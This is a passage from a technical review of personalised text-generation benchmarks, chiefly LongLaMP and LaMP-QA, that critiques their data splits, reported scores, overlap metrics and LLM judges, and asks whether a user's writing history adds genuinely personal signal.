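| LongLaMP-1, email completion | Avocado, the internal email of a defunct company | Subject line and the first 20 to 30 per cent of the email | 93 tokens | 86 emails |
| LongLaMP-2, abstracts | Citation Network Dataset | Title and five keywords | 144 tokens | 120 papers |
| LongLaMP-3, product reviews | Amazon | Product description, star rating and the user's summary | 305 tokens | 34 reviews |
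| LongLaMP-4, topic writing | Reddit | The author's summary of the post | 263 tokens | 50 posts |

The benchmark covers only people who write a lot. Kumar and colleagues required at least 70 papers from each researcher, 50 reviews from each reviewer (before some further filtering) and 16 posts from each Reddit user. The Reddit mean of 50 posts per user is misleading, because the standard deviation is 2,899, which is possible only if at least one "user" has more than 160,000 posts. Perhaps the data set treats all deleted accounts, which Reddit shows under a single name, as one person.

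The inputs reveal much of the target text. Kumar and colleagues obtained the keywords by giving a language model the real abstract and asking for five that reflect its main findings and claims. Users wrote the summaries of their reviews and posts themselves. In the email task, the input includes the opening of the email to be completed, often with the greeting. A model without access to the user's history therefore still receives a sample of the user's writing in three of the four tasks.

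### New users and later texts

Like LaMP, LongLaMP has a user split and a temporal split. The test users in the user split are new to the system, but they have a history, which the model reads when it writes for them.

In the temporal split, each person's latest text goes into the test set, the one before it into the validation set and the third latest into the training set. Everything older becomes the user history. The email collection has too few senders for this, so Kumar and colleagues assigned the latest 10 per cent of each person's emails to the test set, the next 10 per cent to validation, the next 20 per cent to training and the rest to the history. The Reddit data have no dates, so the split for posts is random, although it is called temporal.

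In the user split, the target is chosen at random from everything the person wrote, so the history can contain later texts. For example, a model might generate the abstract of a conference paper with the abstract of the later journal version in its input. This could be one reason why history helps more in the user split than in the temporal split.

### Results in 2024

Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 without training either on the tasks. They retrieved one, two or four items with BM25 or Contriever, and used the validation set to choose the number of items and the retriever. They did not run GPT-3.5 on the private emails. The table shows ROUGE-1 on the test sets.

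| Task and split | LLaMA-2, no history | LLaMA-2, with history | GPT-3.5, no history | GPT-3.5, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, user | 0.351 | 0.392 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| Abstracts, temporal | 0.352 | 0.370 | 0.369 | 0.383 |
| Reviews, user | 0.277 | 0.287 | 0.275 | 0.286 |
| Reviews, temporal | 0.284 | 0.285 | 0.284 | 0.296 |
| Posts, user | 0.218 | 0.254 | 0.277 | 0.290 |
| Posts, random | 0.219 | 0.249 | 0.284 | 0.290 |
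| Emails, user | 0.177 | 0.349 | – | – |
| Emails, temporal | 0.183 | 0.313 | – | – |

The 30 per cent figure is the average of four relative gains in the user split: 9.7 per cent on abstracts, 10.5 on posts, 3.8 on reviews and 96.8 on emails. Leaving out emails lowers the average ROUGE-L gain from 47.6 to 7.0 per cent. In the temporal split, it lowers the average ROUGE-1 gain from 21.5 to 4.9 per cent.

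History also lowered some scores. GPT-3.5's ROUGE-L on posts fell from 0.140 to 0.137 in the user split and from 0.141 to 0.136 in the random split, but its METEOR score rose by about a third in both. METEOR is a measure of overlap that, unlike ROUGE, also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. It rewards covering the reference text more than it penalises extra words, so the posts may simply have become longer. In the temporal split, LLaMA-2's ROUGE-L on reviews fell from 0.140 to 0.136, and its METEOR score on abstracts fell from 0.281 to 0.272.

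### Why emails gain so much

An experiment with randomly chosen emails suggests that most of the gain from including a sender's old email doesn't depend on what that email is about. In the temporal split, LLaMA-2 scored 0.183 without history and 0.173 with a random email by someone else. It scored 0.272 with one random email by the same sender and 0.299 with the sender's closest match to the request, so the random email gave about three-quarters of the benefit of the best match. Using the four latest emails worked slightly better than using the four closest matches (0.326 to 0.313).

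Repeated text seems a likelier explanation for this than a strong personal style. LLaMA-2's ROUGE-L on emails in the user split was 63 per cent of its ROUGE-1 without history and 86 per cent with it. The higher figure means that most of the shared words came in the same order as in the real email. On abstracts the figure was only 56 per cent. Copied signatures, which are useful but which any email program can add, would produce this pattern, as would copied legal notices and form letters.

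The user split doesn't settle the question, because its published scores for a random email by the same sender look like a copying error. Both ROUGE scores, 0.1773 and 0.1111, are identical to those without history.

Some of the repetition may come from the collection itself. The *Avocado Research Email Collection* (Oard, Webber and colleagues, 2015) comprises 279 accounts. Most belonged to employees, but others were shared or system accounts, including one for a conference room. If any of these passed the filters, their standard messages would be very easy to imitate. *Teach LLMs to Personalize* (2023), an earlier study of long-form writing that used the same collection, removed identical documents from each user's history. Kumar and colleagues describe no such step.

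Few people can look at the emails, because researchers must sign two licence agreements to get them. LongLaMP's download page offers only the identifiers of the chosen emails and the code to rebuild the task. *Privacy Regularization* (2021) notes that the licence restricts the emails to research, on strict terms meant to protect the correspondents, but does not say what consent they gave.

### A small model trained on the tasks

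Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned FlanT5-base, which has about 250 million weights. The table shows its ROUGE-1 score in the user split with Contriever as the retriever, and the average length of a history item.

| Task | Tokens per item | No history | One item | Two items | Four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 145 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| Reviews | 397 | 0.204 | 0.215 | 0.201 | 0.192 |
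| Posts | 261 | 0.169 | 0.172 | 0.179 | 0.167 |
| Emails | 191 | 0.175 | 0.263 | 0.313 | 0.295 |

At best, using the author's history improved results by 0.4 per cent on abstracts, about 6 per cent on reviews and posts, and 78 per cent on emails. In the temporal split, the gains were 0.8 per cent on abstracts, 9 per cent on reviews, 10 per cent on posts and 70 per cent on emails. A model that has learned to write abstracts from 13,693 examples apparently gains almost nothing from seeing other abstracts by the same author. But FlanT5-base may also be too weak to use them. Even after training, it scored well below LLaMA-2 without such training on reviews and posts.

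Kumar and colleagues conclude that too many items can hurt performance and that each task needs its own number of items. For this model, the lengths suggest a simpler cause: truncated input. In every row, the best score comes from the largest number of items that totals about 520 tokens or fewer. Software for the T5 family often cuts off input at 512 tokens, and the prompt template puts the old texts first and the request last. With four abstracts in the prompt, a cut at 512 tokens would remove the title and keywords of the new abstract.

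### REST-PG: reasoning about the user before writing

In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), Salemi, Li and colleagues observe that a user's history can be useful even when it doesn't resemble the request. For example, someone who asks about room heaters may have mentioned two small children in another conversation, which makes safety important. Their method, REST-PG, therefore trains a model to summarise the user's interests, knowledge and style before writing the text.

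No data set contains such summaries, so a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters generates them. Its input is the request, the user's history and the user's real text, which it is instructed not to copy from. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters then learns to generate the summary followed by the text, from only the request and five retrieved items.

The summaries may be plausible without being helpful, so the small model goes on to train on its own best work. It writes 32 summaries and texts for each training request. A judge, again the larger Gemma, compares each text with what the user really wrote and gives it up to 10 points, which the system divides by 10 to get a reward R. The system keeps attempts that reach a threshold, at most ten per request, and trains a fresh copy of the model to maximise

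Σ R(x, y, ŷ) log P(ŷ | x, H),

where *y* is the user's text and *ŷ* is the model's attempt, including its summary. The process runs for three rounds. The formula gives better attempts more weight, but the threshold in the main experiments is 1, the highest possible reward. All the attempts that survive therefore count equally.

The table gives the judge's scores on the user split. All four versions read retrieved history.

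| Training | Emails | Abstracts | Reviews | Posts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.297 | 0.414 | 0.653 | 0.227 | 0.398 |
| Fine-tuning with summaries | 0.283 | 0.383 | 0.677 | 0.218 | 0.391 |
| Self-training without summaries | 0.303 | 0.455 | 0.666 | 0.286 | 0.427 |
| REST-PG | 0.306 | 0.485 | 0.708 | 0.324 | 0.455 |

REST-PG improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 14.5 per cent, and self-training alone accounted for about half of the gain. Training the model to write summaries without self-training improved results on reviews but not on average. Results on emails hardly changed under any of the methods, perhaps because retrieval had already supplied the repeated text.

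The same judge gave the rewards and the final scores, so part of the improvement may reflect the judge's preferences. To check the judge, the researchers showed people 100 pairs of texts whose scores differed by at least 0.5, half of the scale. People agreed with the judge on only 73 per cent of these pairs, although such large differences in score should have made them easy to judge. In a second check, scores fell steadily as the researchers replaced more users' histories with other people's. The judge can evidently detect the wrong history, though it could be detecting differences in subject matter as much as in style.

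One of the paper's successes shows a problem with the task. REST-PG correctly wrote that a new paper used ImageNet, a well-known collection of images, because the author's earlier papers had used it. The model self-trained without summaries gave the wrong data set. Both answers were guesses, and a researcher who wanted a draft abstract would be better off with a blank to fill in. LongLaMP also has no requests like the one about heaters, so the results don't show whether REST-PG gives better advice.

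### StylePrism: writing the style down

Kumar and colleagues had already asked GPT-3.5 to describe a user's style and then write using both the description and the retrieved texts. On the validation set of the user split, this raised the best ROUGE-1 score for reviews from 0.298 to 0.309 but lowered it for abstracts from 0.425 to 0.393.

Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, use a description with a fixed structure. StylePrism is a list of 28 aspects of style in seven categories, including sentence length, hedging, opening moves, formality and the use of bullet points. Their method, SP-Refine, needs no training and takes four calls to a language model:

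1. The model reads four retrieved texts and fills in StylePrism. For each aspect it records a pattern and quotes evidence, and for most aspects it also lists habits to avoid.
2. In a separate call, it drafts the new text from the old ones, without seeing this style profile.
3. It revises the draft to fit the profile and the old texts, then scores the result from 1 to 5 on vocabulary, syntax, tone, structure and formatting.
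4. It revises again, starting with the lowest scores and leaving anything with a 4 or 5 alone.

They tested three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, on the three public tasks in the user split. SP-Refine beat LongLaMP's plain retrieval prompt in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2 per cent on average. The table below shows ROUGE-L scores averaged across the three models.

| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Posts |
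|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.192 | 0.132 | 0.119 |
| Four random texts by the user | 0.197 | 0.143 | 0.122 |
| Four retrieved texts, LongLaMP's prompt | 0.223 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Style profile without the texts | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| Draft only (step 2) | 0.248 | 0.168 | 0.151 |
| SP-Refine | 0.254 | 0.169 | 0.152 |

The first draft, which uses the same four texts as LongLaMP's prompt but better instructions, accounts for about 86 per cent of SP-Refine's advantage over that prompt. LongLaMP's prompt for reviews and posts contains little more than an instruction to follow the given patterns, while the drafting prompt includes instructions to work out the author's habits silently, imitate them and check the result. The style profile and the two revisions add little, and with DeepSeek they lowered eight of the nine scores. They helped most with formatting, raising an LLM judge's format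 score for DeepSeek's reviews by about one point out of five.

Random texts by the same user help much less than relevant ones, especially for abstracts. This is the opposite of the email result. An author's papers on the same subject share terms and stock sentences with the new abstract, and this overlap seems to matter more than habits found in all of the author's work.

Because the style profiles are plain text, Patel and colleagues could compare a few of them with texts that the model had not seen. One profile correctly predicted the exact line with which a reviewer signs off. Another correctly predicted the order in which a researcher presents the problem, method, evaluation and results, and came close on average sentence length (24 words predicted, 25.5 actual). But it also predicted that the researcher would avoid personal pronouns, and the real abstract contains "we propose". A person's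 writing varies from text to text, so even a perfect summary of four texts would be wrong about some of the fifth.

Better language models haven't raised these scores much either. Without history, the three newer models scored between 0.347 and 0.377 for ROUGE-1 on abstracts, compared with 0.351 for LLaMA-2 and 0.387 for GPT-3.5. Patel and colleagues warn against direct comparison because their settings differ, and the three are small, fast models. Still, as with LaMP's headlines, even a much more capable model can't determine which of many good versions the author wrote.

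### Comparing results across papers

Later papers often omit LongLaMP's email task, as they do LaMP's. The public release on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has only abstracts, reviews and posts. Patel and colleagues use these three tasks. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026), which guides a model with vectors for a user's style, reports only reviews and posts. The gain of 8 per cent is therefore a fairer comparison for newer methods than the average gain of 30 per cent.

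Papers that use the same tasks can still differ in what they tell the model. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, tested a method that picks one of 400 written descriptions of the user after ten comparisons by a simulated user, who knows the real text. They gave the model a title without keywords for abstracts, and a product description and rating without a summary for reviews. Here are their ROUGE-L scores beside those of Patel and colleagues' DeepSeek model with LongLaMP's retrieval prompt:

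| Task | Mao and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Difference in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.183 | 0.234 | Keywords missing in the first |
| Reviews | 0.146 | 0.170 | User's summary missing in the first |
| Posts | 0.137 | 0.143 | None |

The gap is widest where Mao and colleagues left something out, even though their method had help from someone who knew the answer. The two studies used different versions of DeepSeek and different test texts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that the keywords and summaries help more than many personalisation methods do. For comparison, LLaMA-2's ROUGE-L on abstracts rose by 0.026 with retrieved history.

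Small differences are also hard to trust because Kumar and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the model picked its words with some randomness. LLaMA-2's gain of 0.0007 on reviews in the temporal split could easily disappear in a second run. Salemi and colleagues also report a single run of REST-PG, and their significance tests cover variation between test examples but not between training runs. Mao and colleagues averaged three runs for each user.

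As with LaMP, models may have seen the public texts in training. Kumar and colleagues chose the private emails partly to avoid this. For the other tasks, Patel and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They looked for runs of eight words that appeared in both the generated and the real abstract, but not in the request or the retrieved texts. Thirteen per cent of DeepSeek's first drafts contained such a run, although the model was not shown the real abstract. Many of these matches could be stock academic phrases, but others could come from memorised abstracts. Memorisation would raise scores whether or not the model is given an author's history. It could also exaggerate the benefit of that history if the author's other papers help the model recall the one it is supposed to write.

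## Likeness to the user: what the scores measure

A generated text can score well on LongLaMP because it shares content with the reference text, such as the same complaint about a kettle, or because it matches the user's style. If the scorer is a person or a language model, the text may also score well because it is clear and fluent, even if it doesn't sound like the user. LongLaMP can't measure the user's satisfaction, because the people who wrote the reference texts never saw what the models generated.

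### Two hard cases

Suppose the blunt buyer's real review reads "Lid sticks. Every time. Boils fast, though. Sending it back." The table shows how two drafts score against it. One has the buyer's style but the wrong content, and the other is bland but repeats the key words.

| Draft | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Handle wobbles. Every morning. Pours well, though. Keeping it anyway." | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
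| "I found that the kettle boils fast, but the lid sticks, so I am sending it back." | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

All three scores rank the bland draft first, although the other draft is closer to the buyer's personal style. The ranking is still reasonable for a buyer who wants something to post, because the bland draft only needs rewording, while the other describes a fault the kettle doesn't have.

METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005, separates the drafts most. It pairs up the words that match, including synonyms. If there are *m* pairs, precision P is *m* divided by the length of the generated text, and recall R is *m* divided by the length of the reference. The score is

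10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5(c/m)³),

where *c* is the number of unbroken runs that the matched words form. The first part gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The second part penalises scattered matches. The bland draft matches seven words in three runs and loses 4 per cent of its score. The blunt draft matches only "every", "though" and "it", in three separate places, and loses half.

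Overlap scores and judgements of style can move in opposite directions. When Patel and colleagues used SP-Refine with GPT-5.4-nano on product reviews, METEOR rose to 0.256, from 0.189 with LongLaMP's retrieval prompt. This was their largest gain, but an LLM judge's style score for the same reviews fell from 2.34 to 2.18 out of 5.

They also let a model revise its drafts while seeing the user's real text, with instructions not to copy phrases from it. With DeepSeek and Grok, this raised ROUGE-L by 0.07 to 0.13, whereas the same kind of revision without the real text changed it by 0.014 at most. Part of the difference came from copying, since 57 per cent of DeepSeek's revised abstracts contained a sequence of eight words found only in the real abstract. Most of the remaining improvement in ROUGE seems to depend on knowing what the user wrote on that occasion, which a model cannot work out from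 the user's style.

### Embeddings and authorship classifiers

BERTScore compares meanings instead of words. It pairs each token with the token in the other text whose vector is most similar, then averages the similarities. It would score "returning it" as close to "sending it back", but shared content still raises the score, and the bland review would probably score higher here too.

Style embeddings are designed to represent a text's style and leave out its content. Two of them, Wegmann (named after its first author) and StyleDistance, come from networks trained to give texts similar vectors if they share a style and different vectors if they don't. The score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the generated text and the reference.

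An authorship classifier learns from many texts by a set of known writers and then predicts which of them wrote a new one. The imitation counts as a success if the classifier attributes the generated text to the user. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier evaluation of this kind, which found that language models had significant trouble imitating specific authors. That evaluation needed at least 50,000 words from each author, far more than most users have written. Classifier scores can also be misleading, because in work on style transfer, systems inflated their style scores by inserting random sentences from the target style.

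### Which measures can recognise a style?

Jangra and colleagues tested the measures themselves. Each of their 636 problems contains a reference text by one author and two candidates, and the measure must pick the candidate closer in style. The texts come from short stories, song lyrics, news articles, company emails, scientific abstracts, blogs, food reviews and Reddit posts. There are three settings:

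- **Domain:** One candidate is by the same author. The other is by someone else and of a different kind, such as a song lyric against a food review. The researchers treat this setting as a sanity check.
- **Author:** Both candidates are of the same kind, but only one is by the author.
- **Model output:** GPT-4o writes both candidates in response to the same request, which a model has reconstructed from the reference text. For one candidate, GPT-4o also sees other writing by the author. The measure should pick that one.

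The model-output setting is closest to LongLaMP, because the reference is the author's own text and both candidates come from a model. The table shows the share of correct choices. The last column shows agreement with human raters as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. BLEU is an older score from machine translation that counts shared sequences of up to four words.

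| Measure | Domain | Author | Model output | α with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 | 0.045 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.858 | 0.695 | 0.613 | 0.046 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.103 |
| METEOR | 0.783 | 0.654 | 0.547 | 0.013 |
| Wegmann | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.558 | 0.005 |
| StyleDistance | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.601 | 0.047 |
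| o4-mini as judge | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.597 | 0.062 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 | 0.078 |
| Best combination | 0.967 | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.084 |

GPT-4.1 was clearly the best single measure in the domain and author settings. On model output, its lead over BLEU and ROUGE-L was small enough to be due to chance. The style embeddings distinguished domains very well, but their performance dropped the most when both candidates answered the same request. METEOR was barely better than random guessing in that case.

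The smallest judges scored below chance. They often chose the options "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. Forcing Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to choose one candidate raised its average only to 0.51.

Combining measures helps when all of them are fairly weak. A weighted vote of BLEU, ROUGE-2 and the two style embeddings averaged 0.780 across the settings, compared with 0.733 for BLEU alone. The measures make different mistakes. ROUGE-1 and StyleDistance have the same average accuracy but give different answers on 35 per cent of the problems in the author setting. Adding GPT-4.1 to a vote brought the average to 0.821, hardly above the 0.815 that GPT-4.1 scored alone. Even these gains are optimistic, because the researchers weighted each measure by its accuracy on the same problems. The best combination failed almost entirely on short texts, scoring 0.536 on model output for Reddit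 posts, where the reference averages 38 words.

Jangra and colleagues were surprised by how well word overlap performed, and suggest that long texts contain enough characteristic phrases for it to detect. Its performance may also reflect topic and length. Authors return to the same subjects, so in the author setting a shared topic can reveal the right answer. In six of the eight collections, the personalised candidate was on average closer to the reference in length, which affects overlap scores whatever the style. A third possible explanation, raised by the researchers, is that GPT-4o had seen these public texts in training.

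The answer key for model output is also uncertain, because it assumes that GPT-4o's text is closer in style when the model has examples to imitate. In practice GPT-4o often failed to reproduce ellipses, unusual capitalisation and slang, so a measure that picked the "wrong" text may sometimes have been right.

### Judges that see the reference text

ExPerT (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) uses a language model to break the generated text and the reference into separate points, match them up, and compare them for content and writing style. The bland kettle review could then score high on content and low on style, a difference that a single overlap score would not show.

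The evaluator that Salemi and colleagues used to train REST-PG does not make this separation. It gives an answer 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 points by choosing among five descriptions. The lowest is for an answer unrelated to the reference, the middle one for moderate relevance with inaccuracies, and the highest for complete accuracy and perfect alignment. None mentions style. By these descriptions, the bland review deserves 7 or more and the blunt one perhaps 3. REST-PG's reward therefore mostly favours matching the content of what the user wrote.

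In one test, people agreed with this evaluator on 73 per cent of pairs, and its correlation with their judgements was 0.46. Salemi and colleagues argue that high agreement is hard to reach because only the person who made the request can fully judge the result.

Patel and colleagues ask their judge for nine separate scores, five of them for style. Scoring style separately is better in principle, but they acknowledge that the style scores partly reflect shared content, because the judge compares each output with a reference on the same subject. They did not check the scores against human ratings.

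### Judges without a reference text

*Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) introduces AuPEL, in which a language model makes three separate choices between two texts, based on general quality, relevance to the request and personalisation. AuPEL converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

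The AuPEL paper reports that the method's judgements are more accurate, consistent and sensitive than those of trained human raters, and proposes using it where recruiting the original users would cost too much. But the trained raters do not know the user either, so outperforming them is not evidence of agreement with the user. AuPEL also does not cover general fact-checking, and no judge could verify a claim in a generated review, such as that a product's lid sticks, without the buyer's real review or notes.

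Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, used judges that see the user's history to test what personalisation remains when that history loses its distinctive features. For each of 250 users from LaMP's tweet task, Claude Sonnet 4 reworded a tweet, first with the user's real past tweets in the prompt and then with a neutral version of them. To make the neutral version, Claude removed or generalised ages, celebrity names, family details and niche references, and turned slang into formal prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the result and sent back anything that still looked identifying.

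The rewriting removed all slang, but 48.4 per cent of the histories still contained details of the person's private life, down from 81.6 per cent. According to two LLM judges, 94.8 per cent of the histories kept their original meaning. The judges then picked the more personalised of two tweets, Claude's and the user's real one.

| History in the prompt | GPT-4.1 chose Claude's tweet | Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Claude's tweet | Average |
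|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 42.6% | 49.7% |
| Neutral | 3.6% | 22.4% | 13.0% |

Arefin and Hammad conclude that the features that make a tweet sound like its author are the same ones that could identify the author. The drop with the neutral history is large, and some of it surely comes from lost style. But the neutral history also gives the model examples of formal prose, and a model that imitates them will write worse tweets than one with no examples at all. A condition with no history would have shown how much of the drop came from this. The rewriting also changed names and personal details, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole drop comes from lost style.

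The near-tie with the original history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two judges agreed on only 53 per cent of the tweets. If they had chosen at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on 49 per cent. With the neutral history, the figures are 77 and 76 per cent. The judges evidently agree on which condition is worse, but hardly at all on which individual tweets succeed. The results may also contain recording errors, since in two of the five sample responses that the paper prints for GPT-4.1 with the original history, the judge chose the real tweet but the results column lists the model's tweet as the choice.

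### What judges tend to favour

Arefin and Hammad also review research on the faults of LLM judges. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models recognise their own writing and prefer it. Wataoka and colleagues (2025) traced this to a preference for text the judge finds predictable, whoever wrote it. This is a serious problem for personalised writing, because an unusual style is by definition less predictable. A judge might mark down the sentence "Every time." because it is unusual, even though that is what makes it sound like the buyer.

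Length causes a similar problem. The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which made LLM judges popular by showing that they agree with people about 80 per cent of the time, also reported that judges tend to prefer longer answers. They may therefore give a low score to a good draft for the blunt buyer, because it would be short.

The 80 per cent figure concerns answers for people in general. Dong and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge on behalf of particular people and found low and inconsistent agreement with what those people had said. Agreement rose above 80 per cent when the researchers kept only the cases where the model reported high confidence. Arefin and Hammad used judges from different companies, which guards against a model favouring its own text but not against preferences that the judges share.

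### Human ratings

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu and colleagues had people compare headlines and tweets without knowing which method had produced them. ENOUGH's texts won 60 to 61 per cent of comparisons on consistency with the user's style and 54 to 56 per cent on faithfulness to the task. The raters' agreement (Fleiss' κ) was between 0.41 and 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

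Long texts are harder to rate. Jangra and colleagues gave three raters 396 pairs of outputs, one personalised and one not. The raters gave the same answer 78 per cent of the time on which text covered the request better, 64 per cent on which was closer to the author's style, and 40 per cent on which they would use. A second round a month later gave similar figures. "Both" was the most common answer to every question, which means that much of the agreement was that the two texts were about equal. The three raters picked a clear winner in only 91, 35 and 43 cases on the three questions respectively. The very small values of α in the table of measures come from those cases, which are too few to settle how well any measure matches human judgement.

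Arefin and Hammad showed 15 postgraduates two tweets, one real and one written by a model, and asked which sounded more like the speaker in a Twitter conversation. With the original conversation, seven chose the real tweet, five chose the model's and three chose both. With the neutral version, 14 chose the real tweet. The percentages in the paper are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each result seems to come from a single question.

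None of these raters was the user, so they could judge whether a text resembled samples of the user's writing, but not whether the user would have wanted to send it.

### Does a higher LongLaMP score show better personalisation?

The inference from a higher score to better personalisation needs five premises, and each is open to objection:

1. *The reference text is what the user wants.* It is one text that the user happened to write. On another day the same person might have started with a different point, and someone who dislikes their own writing may want a draft that improves on it.
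2. *Overlap with the reference measures likeness to the user.* Overlap mostly measures shared content. When both candidates came from a model, ROUGE-1 picked the personalised one only 61 per cent of the time.
3. *The gain comes from the user's history.* Better instructions or training on the task can raise the score too, as Patel and colleagues' drafting prompt did with the same four old texts. The right comparison is a system with the same training and instructions but no history.
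4. *What the history supplies is specific to the user.* An old abstract also shows the model what abstracts look like and gives it vocabulary for the subject. Anyone's abstract on that subject might do as well.
5. *The gain is large enough to matter.* Jangra and colleagues' raters often saw no difference between personalised and unpersonalised texts, and many LongLaMP results come from a single run.

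These objections apply less when two methods use the same model, prompt and retrieved texts, because much of the irrelevant variation then cancels out. This makes comparisons within one paper more useful than absolute scores. Such comparisons still don't establish the fourth premise, since one method may simply be better at extracting subject matter from the same texts.

### Swapping in another user's history

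There is a direct test of whether the history supplies anything personal: keep the request and the model the same, and replace the user's history with someone else's. Kumar and colleagues included a simple version in LongLaMP, using random texts by other people. These are GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 scores:

| Task and split | No history | Someone else's random text | User's own retrieved texts |
|---|---|---|---|
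| Abstracts, user | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.416 |
| Abstracts, temporal | 0.369 | 0.382 | 0.383 |
| Reviews, user | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.286 |
| Reviews, temporal | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.296 |
| Posts, user | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.290 |
| Posts, temporal | 0.284 | 0.260 | 0.290 |

For abstracts in the temporal split, a stranger's text helps GPT-3.5 nearly as much as the author's own, so the benefit apparently comes mostly from seeing any abstract. In the other rows, the user's own texts are clearly better. Some of that advantage may come from subject matter, because the user's texts are closer to the request in subject and a random stranger's text may pull the model off topic. The swapped-history check of REST-PG's evaluator has the same weakness.

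A fairer test uses other people's texts on the same subject. Romanova and colleagues name two earlier studies that moved in this direction. Wu and colleagues (2024) retrieved items relevant to the request from other users' histories in LaMP, which improved results on two tasks and worsened them on four. Tests of PRIME, a 2025 method, replaced the user's history and adapter with those of other users at several degrees of similarity, and every score fell.

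For news categorisation, Romanova and colleagues assembled artificial histories from many people's articles, matched to the user's real history in category and wording. Accuracy was only 0.9 points higher with the real history than with an artificial one, and an interval based on their three training runs (−0.3 to 2.1) includes zero. Compared with hiding the real history, showing it raised accuracy by 9.7 points when it contained an article in the same category as the new article, and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points otherwise.

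On LaMP's writing tasks, using the user's own history made almost no difference to the scores. ROUGE-1 for headlines was 0.192 with the user's own history, 0.189 with the history hidden and 0.186 with a random user's history. For scholarly titles, it was 0.501 with either user's history and 0.497 with the history hidden. The method tested compresses the history into eight vectors, which may lose a writer's style, so these figures don't rule out a larger effect for methods that show the model the old texts.

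Liu and colleagues did show the model the texts, and their results are similar. They scaled the combined quality of outputs on six LaMP tasks so that using the user's own items scored 100. The score was 99.1 with other people's items matched for content, 98.5 with random items from other people, and 98.0 when another user's whole history replaced the right one. The user's own items help, but only about as much as a small change to the prompt might.

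None of these studies applies a topic-matched swap to LongLaMP, where longer texts give a personal style more room to show. Such a test could replace each retrieved review with another customer's review of a similar product, and each abstract with one by a different researcher in the same field, without changing the number or length of the texts. The difference between the scores with the user's own texts and with the substitutes would measure the personal part of the gain. Researchers would need to report this difference for style as well as word overlap, and in the email task they would also have to remove copied signatures.

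## Preference: answering for a user rather than writing as the user

A model writing on a user's behalf should sound like the user, but a model answering the user's question should tell them what is useful, which they might never have written themselves. LaMP and LongLaMP mostly test writing on the user's behalf. Salemi and Zamani (2025) argue in *LaMP-QA* that seeking information is fundamentally different, and they built a benchmark for it.

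### The ghostwriter and the adviser

A model can learn to write as a user from that user's old texts alone. To advise the user, it also needs evidence of what helps them, and often knowledge that they lack.

Suppose a reviewer has ended three kettle reviews with "Went chalky in a year. Binned it." Her latest kettle has gone chalky too, and she asks an assistant what to buy next. A model that imitates her well would answer, "They all go chalky. Buy a cheap one and bin it." This is probably close to what she would write herself, so it would score well on likeness. A good adviser would tell her that the chalk is limescale, that vinegar or citric acid dissolves it, and that she doesn't need a new kettle. Her history contains nothing like this answer because she doesn't know it, so a model that imitates her more closely will repeat her mistake more reliably.

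The adviser can still use her history, which suggests that she has hard water and likes short answers. These details should affect which problem the adviser looks for and how it explains the solution, but not whether it shares her opinion of kettles.

### LaMP-QA: a rubric in the asker's own words

LaMP-QA takes its questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a question as its title and a description of what the asker needs. The model receives the title and the asker's earlier posts, but not the description. Gemini 1.5 Pro converts the description into a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. If the title were "Which kettle should I buy?" and the description mentioned hard water and a weak grip, the rubric would include a point for each.

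Salemi and Zamani used language models to remove factual questions, whose answers are the same for everyone, and posts whose descriptions had too little detail to produce a rubric. This left 24,333 questions for training, 2,503 for validation and 2,830 for testing. The questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. On average, a test question has about five rubric points, and its asker has well over a hundred earlier posts.

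An LLM judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, gives each point a mark *s* of 0, 1 or 2. With *m* points, the score is

R = (1/m) Σ sᵢ/2.

An answer that covers two of five points fully, one partly and two not at all scores 0.5.

The judge was more reliable when it marked each point separately, and its preferred answer matched that of human annotators in 73 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked it to pick the better of two answers, swapping their order changed its choice 78 per cent of the time. A smaller version of the judge, with half a billion parameters, matched human preferences only 48 per cent of the time and gave an average score of 0.94, against 0.44 from the large one.

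| Model | No history | Another user's history | Asker's own history | Own history and a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
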